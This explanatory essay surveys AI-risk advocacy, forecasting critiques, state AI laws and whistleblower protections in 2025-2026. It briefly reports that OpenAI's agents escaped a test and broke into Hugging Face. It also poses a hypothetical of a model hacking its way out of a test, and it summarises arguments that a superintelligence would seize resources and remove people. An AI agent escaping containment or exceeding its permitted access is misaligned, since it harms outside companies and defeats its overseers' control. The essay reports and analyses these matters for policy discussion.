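In February, AI Futures Project's *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) estimated that measurable progress had gone at about 65 per cent of the predicted speed. The mean of all the individual predictions was 75 per cent, but nearly half of them concerned computing power, so the team averaged by category and reported the lower figure. The team deserves credit for choosing the less flattering method, though it was still grading its own predictions. In August it raised the estimate to between 70 and 90 per cent.

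Many readers took the title of AI 2027 as a claim that superintelligence would probably arrive in 2027. The team considered 2027 one of the most likely years, but Kokotajlo's median, the date by which he saw a 50 per cent chance, was 2028 even for human-level AI, and he later moved it to 2030. A median can fall later than the most likely year because many separate events could cause a delay. The team gave the example of a market crash, a war over Taiwan and public unrest, each with a 30 per cent chance. A scenario that always follows the most likely course includes none of them, but if they are independent, the chance that at least one happens is 1 − 0.7³, or about 66 per cent.

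Peter Johnson objected that one formula in the forecast behind the story rose so steeply that even "a sloth with an abacus" would reach human-level AI within a few years. The team admitted that it had built the formula hastily, but said it had relied more on another method. According to AXRP, Lifland also changed the model after criticism from the blogger titotal.

The team estimated that humans alone would take about a century to reach superintelligence, and expected AI to do it in about a year. Steve Newman made the broader objection that every part of the research would have to speed up enormously, and a single slow part would spoil the prediction. The team endorsed the researcher Ryan Greenblatt's reply that an AI better than the best scientists at everything would leave no tasks for humans to slow down. Greenblatt conceded that a shortage of computing power for experiments could still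 hold back the research, so his reply answers only part of Newman's objection.

The team's worst prediction was about public opinion. It had expected 4 per cent of Americans to name AI as the country's most important problem in a Gallup poll in 2027, and had defended that figure against critics who thought it too low. By August 2026 the share had not moved towards 4 per cent, although the team thought AI had become much more prominent in other ways.

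### A book for the general public

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* on 16 September 2025. They argue roughly as follows:

1. Engineers do not write a modern AI system line by line. They train it by adjusting billions of numbers, and do not understand how those numbers produce its behaviour.
2. They therefore cannot give it exactly the aims they want, and good behaviour in training does not prove that it has them.
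3. As Nick Bostrom had argued in 2014, a superintelligence with almost any aim would have reason to seize resources and remove people who might interfere, and people would get no second attempt to control it.
4. Governments must therefore stop everyone from building one, through a treaty that they are prepared to enforce by military means.

Yudkowsky and Soares extended Bostrom's case with an account of how companies train current models, and replaced his call for research with a call for a ban.

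The book reached seventh place on *The New York Times* bestseller list for print and electronic non-fiction, and eighth for hardcovers, according to *IABIED is on the NYT bestseller list*. The two men's research institute, MIRI (2026), told supporters in its newsletter that the book might never have made the list without their help, while asking them to buy tickets for a documentary. The ranking therefore reflects organised support as well as general interest.

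Yoshua Bengio, Max Tegmark and the security expert Bruce Schneier praised the book. Business Standard's favourable review, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, found the explanation of how AI works the most valuable part. Adam Becker wrote one of the harshest reviews, in *The Atlantic*. *触媒としての人工知能*, by the Japanese columnist yomoyomo (2026), summarises Becker's objections: the idea of superintelligence is vague, a computer is not a brain, and a machine that seizes resources and removes its rivals is a billionaire's fantasy projected onto software. The last objection is clever but misses the book's argument, in which the machine seeks resources only as a means to some other aim. The vagueness is a more serious problem, because the claim that people get no second attempt depends on how suddenly AI becomes too powerful to correct. Clara Collier, who edits the magazine *Asterisk* and takes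 the danger seriously, complained that the book does too little to defend the claim that this leap would be sudden.

Bareis, Ackerl and Heil (2026) examined 81 peer-reviewed papers on existential risk from AI and found many bold claims with little support. Few of the papers considered infrastructure, politics or the power of large companies. The researchers searched for papers in September 2024, so their review covers neither the book nor "AI 2027". Their criticism seems to fit the book better than the scenario, which deals at length with chips, spending and governments.

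People who fear AI also disagreed about the book's tone. *Book Review*, on Scott Alexander's blog Astral Codex Ten, describes a dispute between moderates, who want to stay on good terms with industry and government, and Yudkowsky's institute, which thinks the public is tired of cautious language. Each side also believes its own style is more persuasive. The message tests favour the moderates, because warnings about extinction moved people least, but Soares's Harvard audience did become more worried.

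The book found some readers in Congress. Looking back on its first year in *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, Yudkowsky, So8res and Sabien (2026) mention that Representative Brad Sherman held the book up in the chamber in January 2026. Senator Bernie Sanders went to Berkeley to question Yudkowsky, Soares and Kokotajlo about the worst case, and posted the video in March 2026. yomoyomo reports that Yudkowsky told him to assume that everyone would die. Six months later, Sanders was working on a bill to pause AI development. He had already called for a halt to new data centres in December 2025, largely because of concerns about jobs and the power of wealthy owners, so the meeting may have given him another reason to support a pause he was already moving towards.

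### The call for a prohibition

On 22 October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published its *Statement on Superintelligence*. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence, not to be lifted before there is both strong public support and broad scientific consensus that developers can build it safely and controllably.

In its 2023 pause letter, the institute had asked for six months without training systems more powerful than GPT-4. The new statement has no time limit and would stop only work towards AI that far outperforms people at nearly all intellectual tasks. A company could therefore support it and continue to improve its chatbots. But regulators would find it harder to apply than the 2023 pause, because they can measure the computing power used in a training run but cannot tell in advance which run will produce a superintelligence. The signatories also did not say who should decide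 whether scientists agree. Sceptics objected that nobody could show such a system to be safe without building it, so the ban would be permanent. Supporters could answer that engineers in other dangerous fields must make a case for safety before they build.

Bengio and Stuart Russell, who had signed the pause letter, signed this statement too, and Geoffrey Hinton, who had not signed the letter, joined them. The statement was unusual for its political range:

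- Steve Bannon, Donald Trump's former strategist, and the conservative broadcaster Glenn Beck signed alongside Susan Rice, who had been Barack Obama's national security adviser.
- Prince Harry and his wife Meghan signed, as did Mike Mullen, a former chairman of the US Joint Chiefs of Staff.
- Paolo Benanti, who has advised the Pope on AI, added his name.

The 2023 letter had relied mainly on scientists and technology executives, whom a politician could dismiss as a faction within one industry. Now a Republican who agreed with Bannon, or a Democrat who agreed with Rice, had political cover for supporting a ban. The signatories could sign for different reasons, because the institute listed lost jobs, lost freedom and national security as well as extinction. Those differences would make it harder for them to agree on a law.

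The heads of the main frontier labs did not sign, and none of those labs stopped working towards superintelligence. The demand was clear about what should be banned but set no deadline, and no government had adopted the ban by the end of the year.

### Briefings in Westminster

ControlAI, a campaign group in London, tried persuading legislators one at a time. Its staff wrote to members of both houses of the British Parliament, usually without an introduction, and offered to explain the risk of extinction from AI. By its own count, the group had briefed more than 70 parliamentarians by May 2025. By December, more than 100 supported its campaign, including the former defence secretary Des Browne. The list of supporters is public, but there is no independent measure of whether the briefings changed listeners' beliefs.

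Supporters endorsed a short statement that called superintelligence a threat to national and global security and asked the government for binding rules on the most powerful systems. The Labour Party had promised such rules in its 2024 manifesto, which made the request easier for Labour members to support than a new policy would have been. The government introduced no bill to establish them in 2025. ControlAI had shown that many legislators would publicly endorse concerns about superintelligence when someone explained them in person. The group also expanded abroad, and in March 2026 Connor Leahy, who was winding down his AI safety company, became its US director.

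### The campaign against OpenAI's restructuring

In December 2024 OpenAI proposed turning its for-profit business into a public benefit corporation, whose directors must consider a stated public purpose as well as profit. The non-profit that controlled the business would own shares in the new corporation but give up control. Investors wanted a simpler structure, and part of a large investment led by the Japanese company SoftBank depended on the change.

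On 11 April 2025, twelve former OpenAI employees filed a brief in Elon Musk's lawsuit against the company. They said OpenAI had presented control by the non-profit as essential to its mission and had used it to recruit them. Outside critics could not have supplied this evidence. Eleven days later, former employees, legal scholars and AI researchers, including Hinton, sent an open letter asking the attorneys general of California and Delaware to keep the non-profit in control. OpenAI has its headquarters in California and is registered in Delaware, and both officials had a duty to protect the non-profit's charitable purpose.

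On 5 May OpenAI announced that the non-profit would stay in control. It said it decided this "after hearing from civic leaders" and talking to the two attorneys general. The reversal was partial, because the company would still become a public benefit corporation and would remove the cap on investors' profits. Under the old structure, profits above the cap were reserved for the non-profit.

The attorneys general allowed the change on these terms in October:

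- The non-profit, renamed the OpenAI Foundation, received about 26 per cent of the company, a stake worth about $130 billion at the time. Microsoft held about 27 per cent, and employees and other investors held the rest.
- The foundation appoints the company's directors and can remove them.
- On questions of safety and security, the directors must consider only the mission and not the shareholders' financial interests.
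- The foundation's safety committee can stop the release of a model. Its chairman, Zico Kolter, sits on the foundation's board but not on the company's.

Critics pointed out that almost all the foundation's other directors also sat on the company's board, so they would be supervising themselves. Musk's lawsuit, which he lost in 2026, did not change the arrangement.

The campaign does well on the first three tests of influence. Its demand was specific, OpenAI granted the central part of it 13 days after the letter, and the company acknowledged outside pressure. The fourth test is harder because OpenAI was already under pressure from others. The attorneys general had been examining the plan since 2024. A coalition of Californian charities had been pressing the state's attorney general for months, mostly over the value of the non-profit's assets. Musk had offered $97.4 billion for those assets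 in February, which made it harder for OpenAI to argue that the non-profit should sell its control cheaply.

The threat of court action by the attorneys general was probably decisive, since they, unlike the letter writers, could have blocked the restructuring. Commercial pressure can't explain the concession, because investors wanted the opposite. The former employees most likely strengthened the officials' case and made it more embarrassing for OpenAI to fight. Only the private discussions between the company and the two offices would show exactly how much they contributed.

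### The laws in California and New York

Gavin Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in 2024. The experts he had appointed, including Fei-Fei Li, published their final report in June 2025 and recommended transparency, incident reporting and whistleblower protection. Scott Wiener had already introduced a narrower bill, SB 53, and in July he added transparency duties based on the experts' advice. Newsom signed the bill on 29 September.

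SB 53 covers developers of models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and places the heaviest duties on those with annual revenue above $500 million. These large developers must publish a plan for assessing and reducing catastrophic risks, which the law defines as risks that could contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. They must publish a report when they release a new frontier model, and send state officials summaries of the risks from models they use internally. All developers covered by the law must report serious safety incidents within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The state can fine the large developers up to $1 million for each violation.

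SB 53 does not require outside audits or the ability to shut a model down, both of which SB 1047 would have required. A company can comply by describing weak precautions honestly, but it can be fined if it does not follow its own plan.

New York's legislature passed a stronger bill, the RAISE Act, in June 2025. Assembly member Alex Bores, who had worked in technology, wrote it with Senator Andrew Gounardes. Their version would have banned companies from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm. Governor Kathy Hochul signed the bill in December after legislators agreed to amendments that brought it close to California's law. The amendments removed the ban and cut the maximum fines from $30 million to $3 million. Companies must report safety incidents within 72 hours, sooner than California usually requires, and a new state office will oversee the companies. The law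 takes effect in January 2027.

Advocates did much of the work on both laws. Encode, the youth group that Sneha Revanur founded, was one of three official sponsors of SB 53, so it helped draft the bill and lobbied for it. But Newsom had vetoed a bill with the same supporters a year earlier. His own experts' advice had changed the proposal, and the largest labs already published safety plans, so compliance would require little extra work from them. The advocates kept the subject before legislators and probably made legislation possible, while the governors and the industry limited what it required.

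### The charge of regulatory capture

In October 2025 Jack Clark of Anthropic published an essay about his fear of the technology his company was building. David Sacks, a venture capitalist and Trump's adviser on AI, replied that Anthropic was pursuing "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". He blamed the company for a wave of state laws that he said harmed start-ups.

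Regulatory capture means a company bends rules to its own advantage. Anthropic had endorsed SB 53, which required little beyond what the company already did, so the law could burden competitors more than Anthropic. Dario Amodei replied that his company preferred a national standard and that SB 53's revenue threshold spared smaller businesses. The threshold answers the complaint about start-ups, but neither point shows that Anthropic had no commercial interest. Sacks's claim about the wave of laws is weaker, because states were already passing AI laws on matters such as privacy in 2023, long before Anthropic endorsed SB 53.

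Sacks and his allies wanted to preempt state AI laws, arguing that 50 different sets of rules would slow American companies down and help China, and that only large companies could afford the lawyers to follow them all. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. Trump signed an order in December directing the Justice Department to challenge such laws in court. Opponents of preemption answered that Congress had passed no general law on frontier AI, so removing the state laws would leave almost nothing in their place.

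### Election money

In August 2025 investors and executives launched Leading the Future, a group of political funds with more than $100 million. The investment firm Andreessen Horowitz and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, were among the main backers. The funds can spend unlimited amounts on advertising for or against candidates but cannot coordinate with them. Meta set up separate funds. Leading the Future chose Bores, who was running for Congress, as its first target and said bills like his would hold back American innovation.

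Bareis and colleagues name Marc Andreessen, the firm's co-founder, among the people whose ties to Vance helped make existential risk central to American policymaking. The firm's spending suggests the opposite, since it paid for efforts to defeat a politician who had written a law on catastrophic risk.

Industry has as much right as campaigners to take part in elections, and some voters may share its fear of a patchwork of laws. Bores replied that the attack showed how little oversight the backers would accept, and he used the attack to raise money. Two former members of Congress, the Democrat Brad Carson and the Republican Chris Stewart, started a rival network to support candidates who favour AI safeguards. Anthropic gave the network $20 million in February 2026. The donation gave candidates some protection against the industry's money, but it also made Sacks's complaint that one AI company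 was financing the movement for regulation more credible.

### OpenAI's subpoenas

As part of its defence against Musk's lawsuit, OpenAI sent subpoenas for documents to at least seven non-profits that had criticised it. In October 2025 Nathan Calvin, Encode's general counsel, wrote that a sheriff's deputy had delivered one to his home while he was having dinner with his wife. He said OpenAI had asked for his private messages about SB 53 and accused the company of using the lawsuit to intimidate its critics.

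Jason Kwon, OpenAI's chief strategy officer, replied that Encode had filed a brief supporting Musk, and that OpenAI wanted to know who was funding its opponents and whether they were coordinating with him. Those were legitimate questions in a lawsuit brought by a competitor. Musk had funded the Future of Life Institute, for example, which also received a subpoena. But messages about a state bill would reveal little about Musk's part in the lawsuit, and Encode denied that Musk funded the group.

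The Midas Project, which tracks companies' safety promises, also received a subpoena, though it had taken no part in the case. Its founder, Tyler Johnston, also denied receiving money from Musk, and said the dispute had made it hard for his small group to buy insurance. Joshua Achiam, then OpenAI's head of mission alignment, publicly criticised his employer, writing that "this doesn't seem great" and that he might be risking his whole career by saying so.

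## Legal protection for insiders who report danger, 2025 and 2026

Joshua Achiam had reason to worry about his career when he criticised OpenAI's subpoenas, because American law gives private employees little protection for speaking out. It mostly protects people who report lawbreaking. The signatories of the "Right to Warn" letter complained in 2024 that many of the dangers AI insiders fear involve nothing illegal. California and the European Union have since introduced new protections, but a federal bill has stalled in Congress.

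### A lawful test that an engineer thinks is unsafe

In an invented example, Marta maintains servers at a frontier lab in San Francisco. The lab plans to test how well an unreleased model can hack, on machines that she believes can still reach the internet. She thinks the model could get out and attack other companies. Her manager disagrees and intends to go ahead, and no law forbids the test. Marta wants to tell a federal agency but fears that the lab will fire her.

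In July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from a test and broke into Hugging Face. Sayidali and colleagues conclude that it is unclear whether the law would have protected an employee if she had seen that risk coming and told the government.

Most American employers can dismiss staff for any reason that no law forbids. Congress has made exceptions one industry at a time, usually after a disaster. After the energy company Enron collapsed, it protected people who report corporate fraud, and after the 2008 crisis it added protections in finance. These laws would help Marta only if her lab had also deceived its investors. The Whistleblower Protection Act of 1989 covers warnings of a "substantial and specific danger" to the public, but only from federal employees. New York protects private employees who report a danger to the public, but Marta doesn't work there. California's general whistleblower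 law covers private employees who reasonably believe someone has broken a law. If the model did break into another company's computers, a prosecutor might find that someone had committed a crime, but by then her warning would be too late.

### The federal bill

In May 2025 Senator Chuck Grassley and five colleagues, three Republicans and three Democrats in all, introduced the *AI Whistleblower Protection Act* (U.S. Congress, 2025). It would forbid employers to punish current or former employees and independent contractors for reporting any of the following:

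- a security weakness that could let someone steal state-of-the-art AI, such as the one William Saunders described to the Senate in 2024
- a breach of federal law in the development or use of AI
- a failure to respond appropriately to a "substantial and specific danger" that AI may pose to public safety, public health or national security.

The bill would protect workers who report to a regulator, a law enforcement agency, the attorney general, a member of Congress or a manager with power to act. It would not cover reports to journalists or the public, so it would not protect a post like the one in which Jan Leike criticised OpenAI.

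Under the AI Whistleblower Protection Act, a worker would not have to be right to be protected, but would need a reasonable belief. Luskin's *What the AI Whistleblower Protection Act Would Mean for Tech Workers* describes the condition as good faith, but the bill is stricter, because a sincere fear with no sensible basis would not qualify.

The bill would probably protect Marta if she went to a federal agency, because she can name the model, the machines and how the model could get out. The lab could argue that her manager had considered her warning and so responded "appropriately", a word the bill does not define. She would have a weaker case if she reported only that the lab's models might one day escape human control. Many insiders' fears of extinction are this general, and a court might not find them specific enough.

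If the lab dismissed her, she could seek a remedy in three steps:

1. She would complain to the Labor Department under a procedure that Congress wrote for airline workers. She would have to show that her report contributed to the dismissal. The lab would then need clear and convincing evidence that it would have dismissed her anyway.
2. If the department had not made a final decision within 180 days, she could sue in a federal court and have a jury hear the case.
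3. If she won, she would get her job back with the same seniority, twice her lost pay with interest, and compensation that included her legal costs.

The standard of proof matters because an employer can usually give another reason for a dismissal, as OpenAI did in a disputed case in January 2026. The airline procedure allows only 90 days for the initial complaint, so an employee who waited a year might never reach court. The six-year period highlighted in Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026) applies to lawsuits, not to the initial complaint.

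The bill would bar contracts from waiving these rights or forcing a worker into private arbitration first. This ban would have weakened OpenAI's old exit agreements, at least for reports to officials. The bill offers no reward for reporting, unlike the Securities and Exchange Commission's programme for financial whistleblowers. It also does not mention equity, though a court might include lost equity in the compensation.

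AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, judges that the bill meets most of the requirements of a strong law but could fail to protect some of the best-placed witnesses. It could miss outside evaluators because it defines an employer as whoever pays the worker, so a lab might escape liability if it retaliated against a testing firm's employee by ending the firm's contract. It could also miss people who report breaches of state AI laws, because it mentions only federal law. Sayidali and colleagues call the bill the strongest proposal so far, but one of them, Karl Koch, founded AIWI, so their view is hardly independent of AIWI's.

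Former insiders clearly influenced the bill's contents. Its clause on dangers that break no law addresses the main complaint in "Right to Warn", published 11 months earlier. The Senate Judiciary Committee's *Support Grows for AI Whistleblower Protection Act* says the bill is needed partly because AI companies allegedly used restrictive severance and nondisclosure agreements. Both the clause and this reason seem to come from the insiders, though Grassley had championed whistleblower laws for decades and may have needed little persuading. He did not adopt the signatories' most ambitious request, protection for publishing confidential information when other channels fail.

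### The attempt to pass it without a vote

The bill went to the Senate's Health, Education, Labor and Pensions Committee, and 22 groups wrote to the committee's chairman, Bill Cassidy, in June 2025 to support it. A year later Grassley and the Democrat Chris Coons proposed nearly identical protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill, which Congress treats as essential to pass.

In late September 2026, Grassley asked the Senate to pass the original bill by unanimous consent, Legal 500 reports. This procedure approves a bill immediately, without a recorded vote, unless a senator objects. Legal 500 does not name an objector, but it described the bill as still pending on 5 November, so either someone objected or Grassley withdrew his request.

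In September 2026, Republican senators blocked attempts to fast-track two AI safety bills (Lau, Frame and colleagues, *September 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*, 2026). One was John Kennedy's bill to require an emergency "kill switch" in advanced AI. Rand Paul objected to it on 16 September (Anews, *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks*, 2026). The other may have been Grassley's bill, but that is a guess from the timing.

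The House version, introduced by the Republican Jay Obernolte, has made no more progress than the Senate version. It had been with the Education and Workforce Committee since May 2025, and by 26 November 2026 the committee had not met to amend and vote on it, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026). Both versions lapse when this Congress ends in early January 2027, unless it passes one first. WFTV's *Senator proposes select committee on AI* reports that Bernie Sanders is expected to take over the Senate committee then. A reintroduced bill might therefore have a more sympathetic chairman.

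### California's narrower protection

Since January 2026, SB 53 has protected employees of frontier developers whose job is to assess, manage or address the risk of critical safety incidents. Employers may not punish these employees for reporting a danger to the state attorney general, a federal authority or a responsible manager, or use contracts to prevent such reports. The employee must have reasonable cause to believe that the company's activities pose a specific and substantial danger arising from a catastrophic risk, as the law defines it. The protection also covers reports of breaches of SB 53 itself.

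Earlier drafts would also have protected contractors and unpaid advisers. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) criticised late amendments for narrowing who qualifies and weakening safeguards. Programmers, server engineers and contractors who notice a danger may have no formal responsibility for safety. Sayidali and colleagues say the federal bill's standard is considerably broader, because it does not require the danger to be catastrophic.

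SB 53's special protection would probably not help Marta, since the lab could say that her job is to run servers rather than work on safety. A colleague on the safety team who made the same report could qualify, but only with reasonable cause to expect catastrophic harm. The attack on Hugging Face killed nobody, and a similar escape would not obviously reach the law's financial threshold of $1 billion in damage.

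Another part of the law may protect Marta better. SB 53 requires large developers to follow their published safety plans. If her lab promises in its plan to isolate dangerous tests from the internet, the planned test would break the law, and California's general whistleblower law would protect her whatever her job title. SB 53's special clauses do protect few people, as critics say, but the law as a whole protects more. However, a company can avoid breaking the law by promising less in its plan.

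Large developers must also give covered employees an anonymous internal reporting channel, send them monthly updates on their reports and brief senior management every quarter. From 2027, the attorney general must publish an anonymised annual summary of the reports received, which should show whether anyone uses the law.

A Utah bill would have given AI whistleblowers a right to sue. It passed a House committee without dissent but died in the state Senate after the White House called it "unfixable" in a February 2026 letter, according to Broadband Breakfast's *White House Called His AI Bill 'Unfixable'* (2026). The administration opposed the whole bill, so its letter is not evidence that it objected to protecting whistleblowers.

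### The European rules

The EU adopted its whistleblower directive in 2019, before AI insiders had become prominent critics. It protects employees, contractors, volunteers, shareholders and job applicants who report breaches of EU law in listed fields. Since August 2026 it has also applied to breaches of the AI Act. Conduct that defeats the purpose of a rule counts as a breach even if it is not strictly illegal. If a whistleblower loses her job, the employer must prove that it had a reason other than the report.

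Unlike SB 53 and the federal bill, the directive also protects some disclosures to the public. An employee can generally go public if the authorities have not taken appropriate action within three months, or immediately if she has reasonable grounds to believe the public is in imminent or obvious danger. This is close to what the "Right to Warn" signatories wanted.

The European AI Office, which supervises general-purpose models, opened an encrypted reporting channel in November 2025. People can use it anonymously and in any official EU language. For the channel's first nine months, the EU's whistleblower directive did not generally protect someone who reported only a breach of the AI Act.

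The AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce systemic risks, so Marta could argue that a careless test is a breach. The lab could reply that the Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market. She could report anonymously from San Francisco, but she would be unlikely to get her job in California back under European law. A colleague in the lab's Paris office would have a stronger claim.

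### What companies publish about their own rules

Marta would probably complain inside the lab first, under a policy that outsiders may not be able to read. In summer 2025, when only OpenAI had published its policy in full, AIWI and other groups launched a campaign asking frontier labs to publish these policies. The campaigners wanted outsiders to be able to check whether a policy covers contractors and who investigates a complaint about the chief executive.

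They also asked companies to publish results, including how many reports they receive and how often the people who make them face retaliation. OpenAI's policy contains no such figures. Lau and colleagues cite a *New York Times* report from September 2026 that OpenAI executives had dismissed employees' warnings about weak oversight of model testing in order to keep releases on schedule. If the *Times* account is accurate, the employees could object but could not get management to act, and a published policy would not have revealed this.

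New rules require companies to have reporting policies but not to publish them. SB 53 requires an internal reporting channel, but companies do not have to make its procedures public. Companies that signed the safety chapter of the EU's code of practice agreed to remind workers of their whistleblower policy every year. The code also requires them to make the policy available, which they can do by posting it online or in another way.

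### The case against broad protection

Companies have a legitimate interest in secrecy. An engineer who reports a weakness may have to describe how a model works or how the company protects it from theft, and a competitor or foreign government would value both. A leaked account of how a model escaped could also help attackers. The federal bill limits this danger by protecting only reports made to officials and managers. But any member of Congress may receive such a report, and the bill sets no rules for how congressional offices should store descriptions of a frontier model's defences.

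The bill also leaves the whistleblower legally exposed. A 2016 federal law gives people immunity for revealing trade secrets to the government in confidence, but only to report a suspected violation of law, and Marta doesn't suspect one. Grassley's bill protects "any lawful act" of reporting, so her lab could argue that she broke the law by handing over confidential documents. Congress could fix both problems by extending the immunity to reports of danger and requiring agencies to keep the material secure.

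Another objection is that the bill covers too many employers. Paul complained that Kennedy's kill switch requirement might reach search engines and doctors' software. Grassley's definition of AI is also broad enough for his bill to cover many hospitals and banks, though it excludes common products such as word processors. But his bill would burden employers much less than Kennedy's requirement, because they would only have to refrain from retaliation, not redesign anything.

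The hardest objection is that insiders may misjudge the risk. Experts disagree widely about the dangers of AI, and someone who thinks every new model threatens humanity could report each release. Officials would have to investigate, and managers might hesitate to dismiss a poor performer who had filed a complaint. The requirements of a reasonable belief and a specific danger would exclude some of these reports, and an employer could still dismiss someone for poor work if it could prove that was the reason.

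A mistaken report would also do limited damage, because the bill would protect Marta's job without giving her the power to stop the test. The agency could ask the lab for its evidence and decide that her manager was right. It would need staff who understand the technology to do this, but the bill doesn't provide them or require the agency to investigate.

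## Resignations and the employees' open letter, January to August 2026

In early January 2026 OpenAI dismissed Ryan Beiermeister, a vice-president whose team wrote the rules for using its products. She had told colleagues that she opposed "adult mode", a planned feature that would let ChatGPT hold sexual conversations with adults. According to Mint's *OpenAI executive who opposed ‘adult mode’ fired for sexual discrimination*, which republished a *Wall Street Journal* report, OpenAI told her the reason was sexual discrimination against a male colleague. She called the allegation "absolutely false". The company said her departure was unrelated to any issue she had raised at work.

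Outsiders cannot tell which account is right. An employee who objected to a product may also have mistreated a colleague, or the company may have used the complaint as a pretext.

Beiermeister had warned that adult mode would harm users, that OpenAI's defences against child-exploitation material were too weak, and that the company could not keep adult content away from teenagers. The Decoder's *OpenAI halts "Adult Mode" as advisors, investors, and employees raise red flags* supports her warning about teenagers, reporting that OpenAI's age check mistook minors for adults in roughly 12 per cent of cases. With 100 million underage users a week, that would be about 12 million people.

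OpenAI shelved adult mode indefinitely in March, but Beiermeister, an executive it had dismissed, probably had little influence on that decision. The company's well-being advisers had unanimously opposed the feature, and other employees had objected too. The Next Web's *OpenAI shelves erotic ChatGPT after staff, investors, & advisors revolt* (2026) reports that engineers also struggled to stop models trained on sexual material from describing illegal acts. Some investors, who could withhold money, thought the likely profit too small to justify the risk to OpenAI's reputation. The company already faced at least eight lawsuits alleging that ChatGPT had contributed to users' deaths.

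### Two resignations on the same day

Mrinank Sharma, who led Anthropic's safeguards research team, and Zoë Hitzig, a researcher at OpenAI, both left their jobs on 9 February. Sharma had studied why chatbots flatter their users and had developed defences against AI-assisted bioterrorism, according to Landymore's *Anthropic Researcher Quits in Cryptic Public Letter*. In a letter posted on X, he wrote that "the world is in peril" from AI, bioweapons and a "whole series of interconnected crises". He added that he had repeatedly seen "how hard it is to truly let our values govern our actions", but he gave no example of Anthropic failing to do so. He planned to take a degree in poetry.

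Hitzig explained her resignation in an essay in *The New York Times*. OpenAI had begun to show advertisements in ChatGPT. She did not object to advertising itself, since the models are expensive to run, but she worried that advertisers could use what people had told the chatbot to manipulate them. People had discussed their illnesses, relationships and religious beliefs with it because they thought it had no ulterior motive. OpenAI had promised to keep conversations private from advertisers. Hitzig believed the promise for the time being, but expected advertising income to give the company a strong reason to break it. Gizmodo's *OpenAI Researcher Quits, Warns Its Unprecedented ‘Archive of Human Candor’ Is Dangerous* describes two remedies she suggested: independent oversight with binding powers, or a trust that would control the data and have a legal duty to act in users' interests.

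Journalists treated Sharma and Hitzig very differently. PC Gamer's *Anthropic AI's safety lead quits with epic vaguepost* made fun of the four footnotes and closing poem in Sharma's letter. Frankie Elliott, writing for the radio station LBC, opened with the news that an AI safety boss had quit to write poetry. Global News' *Anthropic AI safety researcher quits, says the ‘world is in peril’* called the warning "cryptic". Gizmodo thought Hitzig's concern was real and well founded, and contrasted it with Sharma's "vague, unnamed crisis".

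The mockery was partly fair, because Sharma knew how a frontier lab made decisions about safety but gave no example that readers could check. He may have had examples he could not disclose, but without them his letter is evidence only of his state of mind. Hitzig named a product, a promise and two remedies, so anyone could compare them with what OpenAI did later.

Hitzig's complaint about advertising was specific, but that did not guarantee that the public would care. Gizmodo cites a survey by the research firm Forrester in which 83 per cent of respondents said they would keep using the free version of ChatGPT despite the advertisements. The complaint also suited Anthropic, a competitor that had just attacked advertising in chatbots in a Super Bowl commercial, though there is no evidence that the two were connected. Some reports blurred the difference between Hitzig's resignation and Sharma's.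 ABC15's *AI safety shake-up* presented both as signs that commercial pressure was weakening safety at the labs, an argument that was much more clearly Hitzig's than Sharma's.

### Anthropic drops its promise to pause

On 24 February, fifteen days after Sharma left, Anthropic replaced its Responsible Scaling Policy. Since 2023 the company had promised to pause the training of more powerful models if its safeguards could not keep up with them. Anthropic dropped that promise in the new policy and would now consider a delay only if it had both a significant lead over its competitors and serious concerns about the risk.

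Anthropic mainly argued that if careful developers stopped while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, which could make the world less safe. Jared Kaplan, its chief science officer, told *TIME* that it no longer made sense to make such commitments alone while competitors raced ahead. The company also said that its tests often could not show clearly whether a model was dangerous, that no company could provide some of the strongest safeguards by itself, and that the federal government had shown little interest in safety rules. It replaced the old promise with a commitment to publish a roadmap of its safety goals and regular reports on the risks of its models.

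The argument about competitors is reasonable, but it applied equally in 2023, when Anthropic made the pledge. A pledge to pause matters most when a company is under pressure to continue, and the new condition releases Anthropic from it whenever a competitor is close behind. The company can fairly reply that a pledge it would break in a crisis is worse than none, because governments might rely on it. The reports could also give outsiders better information than the pledge did, though they do not require anyone to stop.

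The change is evidence that prominent warnings do not prevent a company from weakening its commitments. Sharma's resignation alone is a poor test of this, because he had not asked Anthropic to keep the pledge. But the company's leaders had heard warnings about AI for a decade and often repeated them, and Dario Amodei had signed the extinction statement in 2023. If warnings could protect a voluntary commitment from competition, one would expect them to do so at Anthropic.

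### Americans turn against data centres

In the same weeks, Americans turned against AI data centers. Lichtenberg reports that Gallup, Echelon Insights and the news site Heatmap separately found that the change came in February and March 2026. Opinion had been evenly split three ways, but now a majority was opposed for the first time.

By September, 64 per cent of respondents to the Reuters/Ipsos poll said it was not "a good thing to build data centers at a rapid rate". Gallup and *The Economist*/YouGov each found that at least 71 per cent opposed a data centre in their own area, more than opposed a nuclear plant. The questions measure different things. Someone who objects to building "at a rapid rate" may only want slower construction, and people often oppose things near their homes that they would accept elsewhere. None of these questions was about whether AI might escape human control.

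Local opposition had already blocked or delayed at least 75 data center projects, worth about $130 billion, in the first quarter of 2026, according to the research group Data Center Watch. Over the summer, Greg Abbott, the Republican governor of Texas, and Josh Shapiro, the Democratic governor of Pennsylvania, moved to pause or restrict construction, although both had welcomed the industry.

Sharma's letter can hardly have caused this change. About a million people saw it in two days, and it did not concern electricity bills, which worried most of the Reuters/Ipsos respondents. But the change makes it harder to judge how much later warnings influenced legislators. By summer a politician could win votes by opposing AI companies without a view on superintelligence. Legislators who then welcomed a warning about extinction may have been persuaded by it, or they may have wanted another argument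 against an unpopular industry. The measures they propose can help show which. Voters' anger about electricity would explain limits on construction or power prices, but not rules on how companies test their models.

### New models and escaped agents

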